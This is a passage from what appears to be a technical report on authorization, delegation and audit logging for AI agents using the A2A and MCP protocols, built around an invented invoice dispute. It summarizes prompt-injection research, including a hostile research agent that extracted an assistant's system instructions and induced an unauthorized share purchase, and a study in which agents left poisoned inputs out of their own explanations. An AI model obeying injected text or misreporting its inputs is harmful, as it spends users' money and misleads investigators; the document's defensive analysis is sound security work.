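      "url": "https://hooks.example.com/a2a",
      "authentication": {
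        "scheme": "Bearer",
        "credentials": "[secret for this task only]"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

An A2A request has no field for the skill that should be used, so the billing agent infers it from the text, as AGNTCY explains. A gateway in front of an A2A agent therefore can't filter requests by skill name, the way a gateway in front of an MCP server can filter them by tool name. The billing agent has to enforce its rules when it acts, for instance when it calls its own accounting tools.

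### Who may see the task

The billing agent opens a task and returns its identifier, say `task-7f31`. From then on, it must check the caller's rights on every operation, including reading, listing and cancelling tasks and registering webhooks. If it didn't check rights when registering webhooks, another customer who learned the identifier could have the task's updates sent to their own server.

The agent must check the caller's authorization before it runs any database query that could reveal whether a task exists. Suppose a rival customer finds `task-7f31` in a leaked log. If the billing agent answers "not permitted" for a real task and "not found" for an invented one, the rival learns that the task exists. A slower reply for real tasks could reveal the same thing. The agent should search only among the caller's own tasks, so that both requests take the same path and get the same answer.

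The A2A specification is inconsistent about how an agent should respond when a client tries to open another user's task. It lists this as an example of an authorization error, with status 403, but elsewhere requires a "not found" error for anything the caller may not access. Only the "not found" error hides the task's existence. `ListTasks` also returns a total, so an agent that counts every customer's tasks before filtering them would reveal how many there are.

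A2A leaves the access rules to the deployer, who can base them on the user, role, project or company. If Harlow Paper grants access by company, any of the buyer's agents can read this dispute. This is convenient for a shared accounts team but unsuitable for a supplier that handles medical claims or staff complaints.

### Credentials in the middle of a task

The billing agent now needs the buyer's goods receipt to confirm that only one delivery arrived. It has no access to the buyer's records, so it pauses the task:

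```json
{
  "id": "task-7f31",
  "status": {
    "state": "TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED",
    "message": {
      "parts": [{ "text": "Please grant read access to goods receipt 5518." }]
    }
  }
}
```

The billing agent must explain what it needs, unless the two companies have agreed on another way to convey it. By default, it must also arrange to receive the credential through a separate channel. The assistant can refuse, negotiate or ask a person. If the assistant were working for another agent, it could pause its task and pass the request up the chain until it reached someone with the authority to decide.

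Companies can agree to send credentials inside A2A messages instead, but every agent along the chain may then see them. In this case, the protocol recommends credentials that only the requesting agent can use, and encryption for any sensitive content.

A2A does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it, as a working draft quoted by AGNTCY states. The draft also says agents must not treat the pause as permission or assume that one approval covers later messages in the same task.

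The remote agent writes the request, so a dishonest agent could ask for every receipt when it needs only one. The model should not answer such requests alone. The host should show the employee which party is requesting access, to which record and for how long. It should take these details from the permission it is about to grant, not from the supplier's text. The employee should decide before the credential is sent, since the billing agent may resume work as soon as it receives the credential.

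### The webhook notification

The correction takes an hour, so the billing agent reports the result by calling the web address from the original request:

```http
POST /a2a HTTP/1.1
Host: hooks.example.com
Authorization: Bearer [secret for this task only]
Content-Type: application/a2a+json

{
  "statusUpdate": {
    "taskId": "task-7f31",
    "contextId": "ctx-22",
    "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED" }
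  }
}
```

The billing agent must include the credentials the buyer specified in its notices, and the buyer must check them. But the `authentication` field is optional, so a client can omit it and register an address that accepts notices from anyone. The protocol recommends a separate secret for each registration. It also recommends that the billing agent reject private and local webhook addresses to guard against server-side request forgery.

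The buyer also has to check that the task identifier belongs to a task it started. One part of the specification requires this and another only recommends it. The same notice may arrive more than once, so the buyer's software must not pay again when it receives a second "completed" notice.

Including the secret proves only that the sender knows it. It doesn't protect the notice's content from tampering, as a signature would. A buyer can rely less on the secret by treating the notice as a signal to call `GetTask` at Harlow Paper's known address, so that a forged notice causes only an unnecessary lookup.

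### Passing rights to a third agent

Before issuing the correction, the billing agent asks the haulier's agent to compare the goods receipt with its delivery log. The haulier's agent needs to read the receipt, so the billing agent has to pass on part of the access it received.

Safe delegation requires each agent to pass on only rights that it received for the task. If R₀ is the set of rights the assistant holds for the dispute, R₁ the set it gives the billing agent, and R₂ the set the haulier's agent receives, then:

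```text
R₂ ⊆ R₁ ⊆ R₀

R₀ = {read receipt 5518, comment on receipt 5518, approve payment 2207}
R₁ = {read receipt 5518, comment on receipt 5518}
R₂ = {read receipt 5518}
```

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. Access should also end no later than the access it came from. If the billing agent's rights last until 10:00, its requests for the haulier should have these results:

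| Requested for the haulier's agent | Within the billing agent's rights? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read receipt 5518 until 09:45 | Yes | Granted |
| Read all receipts | No, it may read only one | Refused |
| Approve payment 2207 | No, although the assistant may | Refused |
| Read receipt 5518 until 11:00 | Not after 10:00 | Refused or shortened |

The comparison must use only the rights the billing agent received for this task. The agent serves many customers, and another customer may have let it approve payments. That permission must not carry over into the buyer's dispute.

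The rule also applies only to rights over the buyer's resources. The buyer can't change Harlow Paper's ledger, so it can only request that the invoice be corrected. Harlow Paper decides whether its billing agent may make the correction, and the agent does so under its own authority.

### Recording the chain in a token

OAuth's token exchange standard (RFC 8693) can carry such a delegation. The billing agent sends the buyer's authorization server its own token and proof of the haulier's identity, and asks for a narrower token. The new token could contain:

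```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "employee-4471",
  "aud": "https://receipts.example.com",
  "exp": 1796463900,
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "goods_receipt", "actions": ["read"], "identifier": "5518" }
  ],
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://agent.haulier.example",
    "act": {
      "sub": "https://agents.harlowpaper.example",
      "act": { "sub": "https://deskassistant.example/client.json" }
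    }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` field identifies the employee whose authority the agents are using. The `act` field (the actor claim) identifies the current agent, and the fields nested inside it list the earlier agents, most recent first. Together, these fields show the receipt server that the haulier's agent is reading receipt 5518 for employee 4471, after the request passed through Harlow Paper and the assistant. The `authorization_details` field, from another OAuth standard (RFC 9396), limits the token to one record, which a scope often can't do.

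The actor claim only records the delegation chain. Under RFC 8693, a server making an access decision may consider only the current actor, and earlier actors are listed for information. The authorization server has to enforce the subset rule when it issues the token, because the standard lets it decide which rights to grant.

A billing agent could also mistakenly skip the exchange and give its own token to the haulier. The receipt server would then identify only Harlow Paper. Binding the token to the billing agent's private key, as DPoP does, would stop the haulier from using the token. The token also discloses the employee's number to both outside companies, so the buyer may prefer a pseudonym that only its systems can resolve.

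### What A2A does not enforce

A2A has no standard field for the originating user or the chain of agents. According to *A2ABreak*, this means that whoever issues a credential in the middle of a task cannot tell who started the chain or which agent will use the credential, and a compromised agent in the middle can keep and reuse credentials it forwards. *A2ABreak* proposes a signed token from an exchange like the one above, carried in a core A2A field or a standard extension. It argues that the protocol itself should define this, because the protection works only if every participant enforces it.

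The analysis also describes a deadlock caused by circular delegation. If three agents delegate to one another in a ring and each waits for its client to supply authorization, none can continue. A recorded delegation chain would help too, because an agent could refuse a task whose chain already contains its own name.

In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) tested five agent protocols, including MCP and A2A, against 11 security principles. They turned each specification into a small formal model and used a program to search the model's reachable states for violations. The program found 33 among the 55 combinations of protocol and principle. A2A fails one of the principles, the subset rule, because an agent can pass on rights it never received.

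This evidence is weaker than the count suggests. The A2A specification doesn't require enforcement of the subset rule, so a violation is a gap in the design rather than a breach of the specification. Zheng and Zhang make the same distinction and suggest raising such gaps as feature requests. Their models are small, with two or three agents and two capabilities, so a principle that held in them might still fail in a larger system.

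They also ran 42 tests on working software and report that the tests confirmed violations. They are withholding the details while they notify the developers, so other researchers can't yet judge how serious the findings are.

The models of combined protocols are more relevant to the invoice example. Zheng and Zhang checked 21 rules across five combinations, such as a program that connects MCP to A2A, and 20 failed. In one attack, text injected into an MCP tool result leads to excessive delegation over A2A. For example, a remark hidden in an invoice could lead the assistant to give Harlow Paper's agent more rights than it needs. Zheng and Zhang assumed that an injection can succeed, so their results show that the protocols don't contain the damage, but not how often it would happen.

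### A partner that misuses the conversation

In October 2025, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, demonstrated attacks by a remote agent that the victim had chosen to contact. A user asked a financial assistant for news about the AI market, and the assistant passed the request over A2A to a research agent that Unit 42 controlled.

In the first attack, the research agent asked a series of harmless-looking follow-up questions before delivering the news. In its answers, the financial assistant gradually disclosed its system instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the second, the research agent inserted instructions that made the assistant use its `buy_stock` tool to buy ten shares without the user's consent. The user received the expected news summary both times. The extra exchanges were visible in the developer's interface, but a typical chat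 application would hide them.

Unit 42 says that this is not a vulnerability in A2A itself and that it has not seen the attack in real use. It published two successful demonstrations but no success rate, so they don't show how often the attack would fail against other models. A hostile MCP server can also change its behaviour during a session, as Deadbugz did, so Unit 42 is too reassuring when it argues that MCP servers can't mount such attacks because they usually keep no history and use no model.

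Stronger authentication would not have prevented the purchase, because the assistant was in contact with the agent it meant to reach. The subset rule would not have prevented it either, because the research agent received no right to trade and never called the tool. It persuaded the assistant to use the assistant's own right to trade, which makes the assistant a confused deputy.

Unit 42 considers the most effective defence to be requiring confirmation of sensitive actions through a channel the model can't influence, such as a push notification. It also proposes that the client compare each message from the remote agent with the original request and end the conversation if the topic drifts. This check would probably catch a share purchase during a news search, but it might miss a question about the user's portfolio, which a real research agent could reasonably ask. A more dependable measure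 is to give the part of the assistant that talks to outside agents no trading tool and no access to earlier chats.

### Tests of delegation controls

*AIP* (2026) proposes tokens that record each delegation and limit its depth, for use with both MCP and A2A. In a test of six attack types, these tokens blocked all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens blocked four of the types, including forged tokens and attempts to widen a scope, but missed delegation chains that were too long and delegations with no stated context for the audit record. An authorization server could catch the long chains without a new token format by counting the nested actors, though it would need a rule for how many to allow.

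*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested its own delegation rules in 99 scenarios with two to eight hops. As intended, the rules accepted all 23 legitimate chains and refused the other 76. The local check took a median of 0.05 milliseconds.

The same paper also tested the controls on InjecAgent, a public set of 1,054 prompt injection cases. The controls reduced successful data theft from 100 percent to zero, but attacks that caused direct harm still succeeded in 60.4 percent of cases. The attacks that still succeeded each used a single permitted action, like the share purchase. Stopping them requires checking the action's arguments, such as which share the agent may buy and how many.

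Repeating the same attack many times adds little evidence. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) reports running five attacks 100 times each, including impersonated senders and replayed requests. It notes that the repetitions describe fixed behaviour for those attacks and don't estimate the chance of detecting others. The same caution applies to the 600 attempts on AIP, which are six attacks repeated 100 times each.

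That study also covers, as a separate case, an attacker who is an authorized agent in the middle of the chain and has legitimate access to the signing keys. This case is harder for any scheme based on shared keys, because a valid signature doesn't identify which key holder made it.

### Whether existing web standards are enough

A2A's designers chose to reuse existing standards for security. Companies already have login systems, tested libraries and staff who understand them, and a new identity format would bring mistakes of its own. The competing proposals would add rules or credentials on top:

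| Approach | What it provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A2A with OAuth and token exchange | Authentication, narrow tokens and a record of the chain | An agreed way to carry the chain in A2A |
| AGNTCY's task-based access control | Per-tool rules and human approval, checked at each call | Permissions tied to one A2A task |
| InterSAGE | Signed limits on each agent and on the agents it creates | Formal proofs, performance tests and wide adoption |

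With AGNTCY's system, an administrator lists the tools each agent may use and marks those that need human approval. The system checks these rules at each call, so a change can take effect on the next call without waiting for a token to expire. This already works for MCP calls, which include the tool's name. The permissions are standing ones that belong to the agent rather than to a single task.

AGNTCY identifies three gaps: A2A requests lack a field that declares the intended operation, approval rules aren't connected to A2A's paused state, and no one has defined a credential that covers a single task. An A2A extension could supply the field. The assistant would declare `correct-invoice`, and the billing agent could refuse a message that actually contained a request to change the bank details. The declaration must only narrow the assistant's existing permissions, since otherwise a caller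 could gain rights by claiming them.

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more extensive addition, in which each agent has a signed identity card that names its developer, code, operator and deployment, and sets the maximum permissions it can ever have. An agent can give the helpers it creates only a subset of its own rights, and revoking its card also revokes theirs. The signatures fix these limits in advance, so a mistake in a company's access policy can't widen them.

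InterSAGE fits the invoice example less well. Helpers inherit their creator's tenant, and the design does not allow delegation across tenants, so Harlow Paper could not use it to pass rights to the haulier. Agents from different companies instead agree on a session limited to the capabilities they share. Taken literally, this would exclude correcting the invoice, because only the supplier may do that. The design also relies on a registry to establish trust in every agent, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attack on the registry would be catastrophic. Their paper sets out an architecture and leaves proofs, speed measurements and adversarial tests to later work.

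Existing standards provide much of what is needed to control access to the buyer's own records. Every token for the receipt server has to come from the buyer's authorization server, so the buyer can enforce the subset rule there regardless of what A2A leaves undefined. To do this, the buyer needs token exchange, short token lifetimes and an agreement with Harlow Paper about how Harlow's agent will request tokens for others.

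The case for a common addition is stronger when each company in a chain has its own authorization server. The haulier may then have to rely on Harlow Paper's account of what the buyer approved, and without a common addition each pair of companies would invent its own format for that account. Neither approach controls information the buyer has already sent. Once the haulier's agent has read the receipt, it can keep a copy after the token expires, and only the contract between the companies limits what the haulier does with that copy.

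## Auditability: reconstructing what an agent did

To enforce a contract with a supplier, a company needs an audit trail that shows what its agent sent and received, and who authorized the exchange.

### A payment that went wrong

The following case is invented and continues the dispute with Harlow Paper. An employee asks the desktop assistant to get the double delivery charge on invoice 2207 corrected and then pay the corrected invoice. The assistant uses two MCP servers and one A2A agent:

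| Time | Step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Calls `search_invoices` on the invoice server | Two open invoices: 2207 for EUR 2,600, and 2270 for EUR 6,950, for paper that has not arrived |
| 09:03 | Sends the complaint to Harlow Paper's billing agent | The agent opens `task-7f31` |
| 10:04 | Fetches the completed task | Corrected invoice 2207-C for EUR 2,420, with a reminder that 2270 is still open |
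| 10:05 | Calls `pay_invoice` on the payment server | The server pays invoice 2270 |

The company has paid EUR 6,950 for paper it doesn't have. The model may have confused two similar numbers, or followed the supplier's reminder as if it were an instruction. Somebody may have altered a tool description. The payment server may have received the right number but paid the wrong invoice. Each cause would need a different fix. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), which covers securing the agent OpenClaw, warns that without a trace of the agent's decisions, investigators can hardly tell a prompt injection from an ordinary mistake.

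The investigator has to settle these questions:

| Question | Record to check | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the employee ask for? | The original request | Host |
| Where did the number 2270 come from? | Full tool results and A2A messages | Host, invoice server, Harlow Paper |
| Had a tool's definition changed? | Hash of the definition the model received | Host |
| What did the agent ask the payment server to do? | The call's arguments | Host, gateway, payment server |
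| Whose authority did it use? | User, client and scope from the verified token | Gateway |
| Why did the company's rules allow it? | The policy decision and the version of the rule | Gateway |
| Who approved it, and what did they see? | The approval and the text on the screen | Host |
| What did the server actually pay? | The payment record | Payment server, bank |
| Why did the billing agent mention 2270? | Harlow Paper's own logs | Harlow Paper only |

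*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes developers responsible for building logging into the agent and deployers responsible for configuring and protecting the logs. When several agents work together, whoever operates the software that coordinates them (the orchestration layer) must keep the audit trails coherent. In the invoice case, nobody operates such a layer for both companies, so the buyer must agree with Harlow Paper beforehand on which logs each will keep and when the other may see them.

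### One log entry

The company could combine records from the host, the gateway and the payment server into this entry for the 10:05 call:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-03T10:05:41Z",
  "trace_id": "4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736",
  "user": "employee-4471",
  "agent": "desk-assistant/instance-17",
  "client": "https://deskassistant.example/client.json",
  "server": "https://payments.example.com/mcp",
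  "tool": "pay_invoice",
  "tool_definition": "sha256:[hash of the full definition]",
  "arguments": { "supplier": "Harlow Paper", "invoice": "2270" },
  "permission": { "scope": "payments:create", "token_id": "tok-8812" },
  "policy": {
    "decision": "allow_if_approved",
    "rule": "payments-under-10000",
    "version": 14
  },
  "approval": {
    "by": "employee-4471",
    "time": "2026-12-03T10:05:38Z",
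    "screen_text": "store://approvals/5520"
  },
  "result": { "status": "paid", "amount_eur": 6950, "payment_id": "pay-30915" }
}
```

This entry shows that the agent asked for invoice 2270, so the payment server carried out the request as given. It also shows that the rule was weak, because it checked the amount but not whether the invoice was the one in the employee's request. The approval record matters because a dialog can hide what the user is confirming, as Cursor's did in the WhatsApp demonstration.

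Each log entry must take the identities of the user and client from the verified token, not from `clientInfo`. The entry contains an identifier for the token but never the token itself. The company should also log refused calls, because a run of refusals may be the first sign of an attack.

Even good logs can't show which agent acted if several agents share a credential. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an industry survey in which 45.6 percent of organisations ran agents on shared API keys and only 21.9 percent treated agents as identities of their own.

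The entry also doesn't contain what the model had read before it proposed the payment. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) calls for the model's complete inputs and the inputs and outputs of other components, such as filters. In the invoice case, the model's inputs include the system instructions, the tool descriptions, the search results and the supplier's message. Only the host has all of them in the form the model received.

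### Following a request from program to program

The host, two servers and a supplier each keep their own log. A shared trace identifier lets an investigator find the entries that belong together. Both protocols can use W3C Trace Context, a web standard that puts the identifier in a field called `traceparent`:

```text
00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
│  │                                │                │
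│  trace ID, same for every step    calling step     flags
version
```

In an MCP request, the client puts the field in the `_meta` object:

```json
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
}
```

In an A2A request, it goes in an HTTP header:

```http
traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-b7ad6b7169203331-01
```

The trace ID is the same in both, but the other identifier differs because a different step made each request. A program that receives the field records the caller's step as the parent of its own. From these links, tracing software can rebuild the tree:

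```text
Employee's request
├── search_invoices      invoice server
│   └── query            accounting database
├── task-7f31            Harlow Paper
└── pay_invoice          payment server
    └── transfer         bank
```

Several MCP development kits already sent trace data in `_meta` before the July 2026 revision added the practice to the specification. Other keys in `_meta` can have a prefix that names their owner, but SEP-414 leaves `traceparent` unprefixed. A trace would break between two kits if only one of them used a prefix.

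A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, which predates version 1.0, recommends that agents pass on the trace headers and log task identifiers, but requires neither. Harlow Paper may ignore the header and start its own trace. Even if it keeps the trace ID, the buyer can't see its internal steps unless Harlow Paper shares them. Both companies should therefore log `task-7f31` as a second link between their records. If the host loses the identifier, it can recover it with `ListTasks`, which, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, returns up to 100 tasks per page and can filter them by conversation.

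A trace ID does not prove identity, because the caller writes it and could copy one from another request. Baggage, a companion field for arbitrary values, has the same weakness. Kube Agentic Networking, a project for running agents on Kubernetes, proposes using baggage to carry the identifier of the user who delegated authority. This is convenient inside one company, but the value is unsigned and may reach suppliers. The host should remove baggage from requests that leave the company and rely on tokens for identity.

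*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller extension to MCP. Each call would include an identifier for the whole chain, a summary of the delegation and a reference to the applicable policy. The server would sign its response and add a reference to its own audit record, so an investigator could use the host's entry to find the matching one on the server. The paper illustrates the design with worked examples, so it doesn't establish how well the extension performs in use.

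### What OpenTelemetry covers

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines how programs record and export traces. Its conventions give each kind of step and each field a standard name, so tools from different vendors can read the same trace. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, notes that ordinary tracing had names for web requests and database queries but not for invoking an agent. The conventions now define operations for creating an agent, invoking an agent and executing a tool. TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, adds planning steps and separate records for the client and server sides of an MCP call.

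The conventions cover only part of the log entry above. The table follows the version that OpenTelemetry published before it moved them to a separate repository:

| Field an auditor needs | In the agent and tool conventions? |
|---|---|
| Agent's name, identifier and version | Yes |
| Model requested and model that answered | Yes |
| Tool's name and the call's identifier | Yes |
| Arguments and results | Yes, but only if the operator switches them on |
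| Full tool definitions | Yes, but off by default because of their size |
| Delegating user, policy decision, approval | No |

TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* explains the last row. The conventions suit a developer who wants to know which build failed, but an auditor wants to know who authorised the agent and under what limits. An organisation can add its own fields to record this authorisation, but other companies' tools won't recognise them.

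The conventions still have "Development" status, so field names can change, and operators should record which version they use. They also shouldn't treat ordinary traces as the audit trail, because many tracing systems keep only a sample of requests to save storage and could discard the record of invoice 2270's payment.

### Why MCP deprecated its Logging feature

MCP's Logging feature let a server send structured messages to the client, which could set a minimum severity for them. The July 2026 revision deprecated the feature. Van Gent (2026) gives two reasons in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*: mature logging tools already do the job better than a channel inside the protocol, and the extra message types made every client and server more complex for little benefit.

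Model Context Protocol (2026) names two replacements for the old feature. Local servers can write to standard error, a text output that every process has, and any server can use OpenTelemetry. The old feature will keep working for at least twelve months after the July release, but the Python development kit now displays a warning when a program uses it.

Auditors lose little without MCP's logging feature, which was a debugging aid. It carried only the messages a server sent, so a malicious server could send none or send false ones. Standard error is no better as an audit trail, because a host may discard the text when the process ends. MCP leaves the audit trail to whoever deploys the agent.

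### A test of reconstruction from logs

In the invoice case, the number 2270 appears in both the invoice search and the supplier's message, which were recorded before the payment. Suppose the assistant saved a note that it based the payment on input `in-3`. To find out which record `in-3` refers to, the investigator needs the table that links the assistant's labels to the stored records.

Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, tested what happens when this table is missing. They took 64 logged actions from agents in a simulated bank and had two AI models read the logs as investigators. One question was which earlier records contained a particular value, such as an account number. Another was which of those records the agent had cited. In 28 cases, nobody could answer the question about citations without the table, so the correct response was to say that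 the evidence was insufficient:

| Response in the 28 cases | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No table: rightly declined to answer | 7 | 2 |
| No table: made an unsupported claim | 21 | 26 |
| Unsupported claims that happened to be right | 12 | 22 |
| With table: gave the correct, supported answer | 21 | 24 |
| With table: made an unsupported claim | 5 | 4 |

Sonnet found every record that contained the value in all 64 cases without the table and in 62 with it. Its errors without the table came from guessing the missing link. Most of the guesses were right, which makes them dangerous in an investigation, because nobody can tell a right guess from a wrong one without the missing evidence. A second AI reader is also a poor check, because in 11 cases both models made the same unsupported claim and it happened to be true.

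A simple program that matched text and looked up labels in the table gave the justified answer every time. For questions of this kind, an organisation should use such a program and have the language model summarise the program's findings. The study didn't include human investigators. Yun and colleagues removed the tables themselves, so the study doesn't show how often real logs lack them.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) found that publicly available agent software, in its default settings, is not ready for auditing. It also tested a way to work out which agent wrote each part of a shared text after the names and logs are gone. The method can't recover which agents communicated with one another, which an investigator looking into a chain of suppliers would need to know.

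*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, is more encouraging about auditing a single agent. Within one session, investigators can often follow the stored messages from the user's request through the model's reasoning to the tool call. The study sorts actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent inferred from an ambiguous instruction, those it started by itself, and those nobody can classify. The payment of 2270 wasn't directly instructed, and the stored messages may not show which of the other classes it belongs to.

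### Why the agent's own explanation is not enough

If the investigator asks the assistant why it paid invoice 2270, it might give a plausible answer, such as that the supplier's correction had replaced invoice 2207 with 2270. The model writes this answer as it writes any other text, by producing words that fit the conversation. It has no stored record of what caused its earlier choice, and it may be basing its explanation on the same log the investigator is reading.

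Explanations written at the time of the action have a similar weakness. While preparing their test data, Yun and colleagues ran 54 attacks in which an agent read injected text and had to list the inputs behind each action. Four attacks led to an unauthorized action that the researchers could trace to an earlier input. In all four, the agent left the poisoned input off its list for that action, though in two it had cited the input earlier. Four cases from one model on one task are too few to establish a general rate, but in each of them an investigator who trusted the list would have missed the poisoned input.

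The Singapore Consensus asks developers to log reasoning traces, including the plans an agent rejected. These traces are worth keeping as evidence of what the model wrote before it acted. A trace containing "the supplier wants 2270 settled" would give the investigator a good lead, although the model could have written that and still acted for a different reason.

A stronger test is to run the agent again from the saved inputs, with and without the suspect text. If the assistant paid 2270 in nine of 20 runs with the supplier's reminder and in none of 20 without it, the reminder very probably contributed. The test needs complete inputs and a model that the provider still offers, and it can fail even then. In the one suitable case that Yun and colleagues had, the agent didn't repeat its mistake in two runs with the text or in two without it. The OpenClaw study concludes that even a complete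 record of inputs can't guarantee a single explanation, because models can respond differently to identical inputs.

### Detecting altered records with a hash chain

Someone who made or profited from the wrong payment might edit the log afterwards. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Each record has a hash computed from its own content and the hash before it:

```text
h(i) = H(h(i-1), record i)
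```

Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody can feasibly find a different record with the same hash. A toy function shows the arithmetic. Let each record be the amount of a payment, start with h(0) = 0, and let H multiply the previous hash by 31, add the amount and keep the remainder after division by 1,009:

| Record | Amount | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 31 × 0 + 480 = 480 | 480 |
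| 2 | 6,950 | 31 × 480 + 6,950 = 21,830 | 641 |
| 3 | 125 | 31 × 641 + 125 = 19,996 | 825 |

Suppose someone changes the amount in record 2 to 2,420, the sum the company should have paid. The hash of record 2 becomes 147, which doesn't match the stored 641. If they also replace 641 with 147, the hash of record 3 becomes 646, which doesn't match the stored 825.

A culprit who can rewrite the whole log can replace that hash too, and the chain will still look intact. The company therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to a place that the log's administrators can't change, such as a separate account or an outside timestamping service. If that service received 825 at 10:30, any later version of the three records whose last hash is 646 is false. The culprit can still rewrite or delete records added since the last hash was sent, so a payment system might send one every minute.

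The chain can't detect that a record was never written or was false from the start. If the gateway is bypassed or compromised, the chain will preserve an incomplete or invented history. The buyer's chain also can't settle a dispute over what Harlow Paper's agent wrote, because the buyer made the entry. The billing agent would have to sign its messages to settle that dispute.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that the system automatically produce a linked, tamper-evident record of every decision, so that an auditor can see which records are missing. This is a sound aim, but the paper's claim that such a system can't become opaque to auditors is too strong. The guarantee covers only decisions that pass through the system, and calls to a local MCP server that an employee starts from a configuration file might bypass it.

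### Personal data in the log

Complete records help investigators but create another store of sensitive data. The invoice search might return a remark about an employee's sick leave, and the log would keep it long after the assistant had finished with it. An organisation can limit this in several ways:

| Method | What the investigator can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Store everything in the log | Read every argument and result | Everyone with access to the log can read them too |
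| Store a digest (hash) of the content | Check whether a known text matches | Can't recover an unknown text |
| Redact personal data before storage | Follow invoice numbers and amounts | May remove the detail that explains the incident |
| Store content separately, with a reference in the log | Read it after obtaining permission | A second system to secure |
| Delete content after a fixed period | Read recent content | Late discoveries come too late |

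Digests protect short values poorly. A four-digit invoice number has only 10,000 possibilities, so a computer can hash them all in a fraction of a second and compare the results with the digest. A keyed digest prevents this as long as the key stays secret, because nobody can compute it without the key. It may still count as personal data for the organisation that holds the key.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says software should not record instructions, inputs and outputs by default. For production systems that handle sensitive data, it recommends storing them separately under their own access controls, with only references in the trace. Separate storage works well with a hash chain. If the chained record contains a keyed digest instead of the content itself, the company can delete the sick-leave remark after six months without breaking the chain.

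Anyone who switches tracing on with the default settings may wrongly assume that it records everything. In the invoice case, a trace without arguments would show that the agent called `pay_invoice` at 10:05, but not that it asked for 2270. A reasonable compromise is to log the invoice number and amount in full and keep free text in the separate store. The number and amount are essential to any investigation and reveal little about anyone.

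*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, even before anyone has reported one. It also discusses zero data retention, under which a model provider keeps none of a customer's inputs or outputs. This protects confidential data but leaves the provider with nothing to give an investigator, so the customer's own host must keep the record.

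### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. These include AI for the uses listed in its Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or assessing a person's creditworthiness, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Paying a supplier's invoice isn't on the list, so the requirement normally wouldn't apply to the assistant in the example. It could apply if the company used the assistant to screen job applications.

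Three articles set out the duties:

| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, through the system's design | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider, which develops the system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system in its work | Monitor the system's operation and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

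Providers and deployers must keep logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, may set a different period. A company that builds a high-risk agent for its own use is both provider and deployer. A company that gives a general-purpose assistant a high-risk purpose can also become its provider and take on a provider's duties.

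Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system and to monitor it in use, but it doesn't prescribe their format. It lists required contents only for remote biometric identification systems, including the times of each use and the people who verified the results. It doesn't mention tool definitions, delegation or hash chains, so a provider has to work out which of these its agent needs.

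These duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The 2026 Digital Omnibus on AI postponed that date to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. An organisation designing a high-risk agent now therefore has about a year before the first deadline. Article 26 requires a deployer to keep only the logs "under its control". If a high-risk agent handed work to a supplier over A2A, its deployer would have to keep its own record of the exchange, but Article 26 would not give it access to the supplier's logs.

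## Official guidance and the state of deployed servers

For agents outside the EU AI Act's high-risk categories, official security documents mostly give advice. On 20 May 2026, the NSA (2026) released an information sheet on MCP for organisations that use the protocol in production or for high-stakes work. The sheet does not cover A2A, and it describes the November 2025 revision of MCP, the latest at the time.

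### The NSA's diagnosis

The NSA's main criticism is that MCP spread faster than its security developed. The agency compares MCP with early web protocols, whose loose rules gave developers freedom but left them unsure how to use the protocols safely. Many of its concerns match the cases in earlier sections: missing authentication, poorly managed tokens, servers that change after the user has approved them, and logs that record too little.

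The NSA also warns about servers being reused for other purposes. A developer might put a weather server online without restrictions because the data is harmless, and somebody might later use it to look up staff or equipment at a location. MCP has no built-in way to separate the two uses.

Another concern is that agents may handle the same request differently. When asked to plan a trip, one agent may connect the request with an earlier email about a holiday, while another may treat it as new. An attacker who can plant messages beforehand may be able to steer the first agent.

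Attackers can also exhaust a server with malformed, recursive or needlessly complex requests. Operators may struggle to distinguish such an attack from heavy legitimate traffic.

### Nine groups of recommendations

The NSA's recommendations serve the five requirements unevenly:

| Recommendation | What the NSA advises | Requirement it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Choose supported projects | Prefer maintained servers, and review their code strictly | None directly, since it concerns the server's origin |
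| Design for boundaries | Group tools by the sensitivity of their data, and filter outgoing connections | Data privacy, least privilege |
| Validate parameters | Check each argument's format, size and context | Isolation |
| Constrain and sandbox tools | Use operating-system controls to limit files, networks and privileges | Isolation, least privilege |
| Sign and verify messages | Add signatures, expiry times and protection against replay | Authentication |
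| Filter outputs | Treat each tool's output as untrusted input to the next step | Data privacy |
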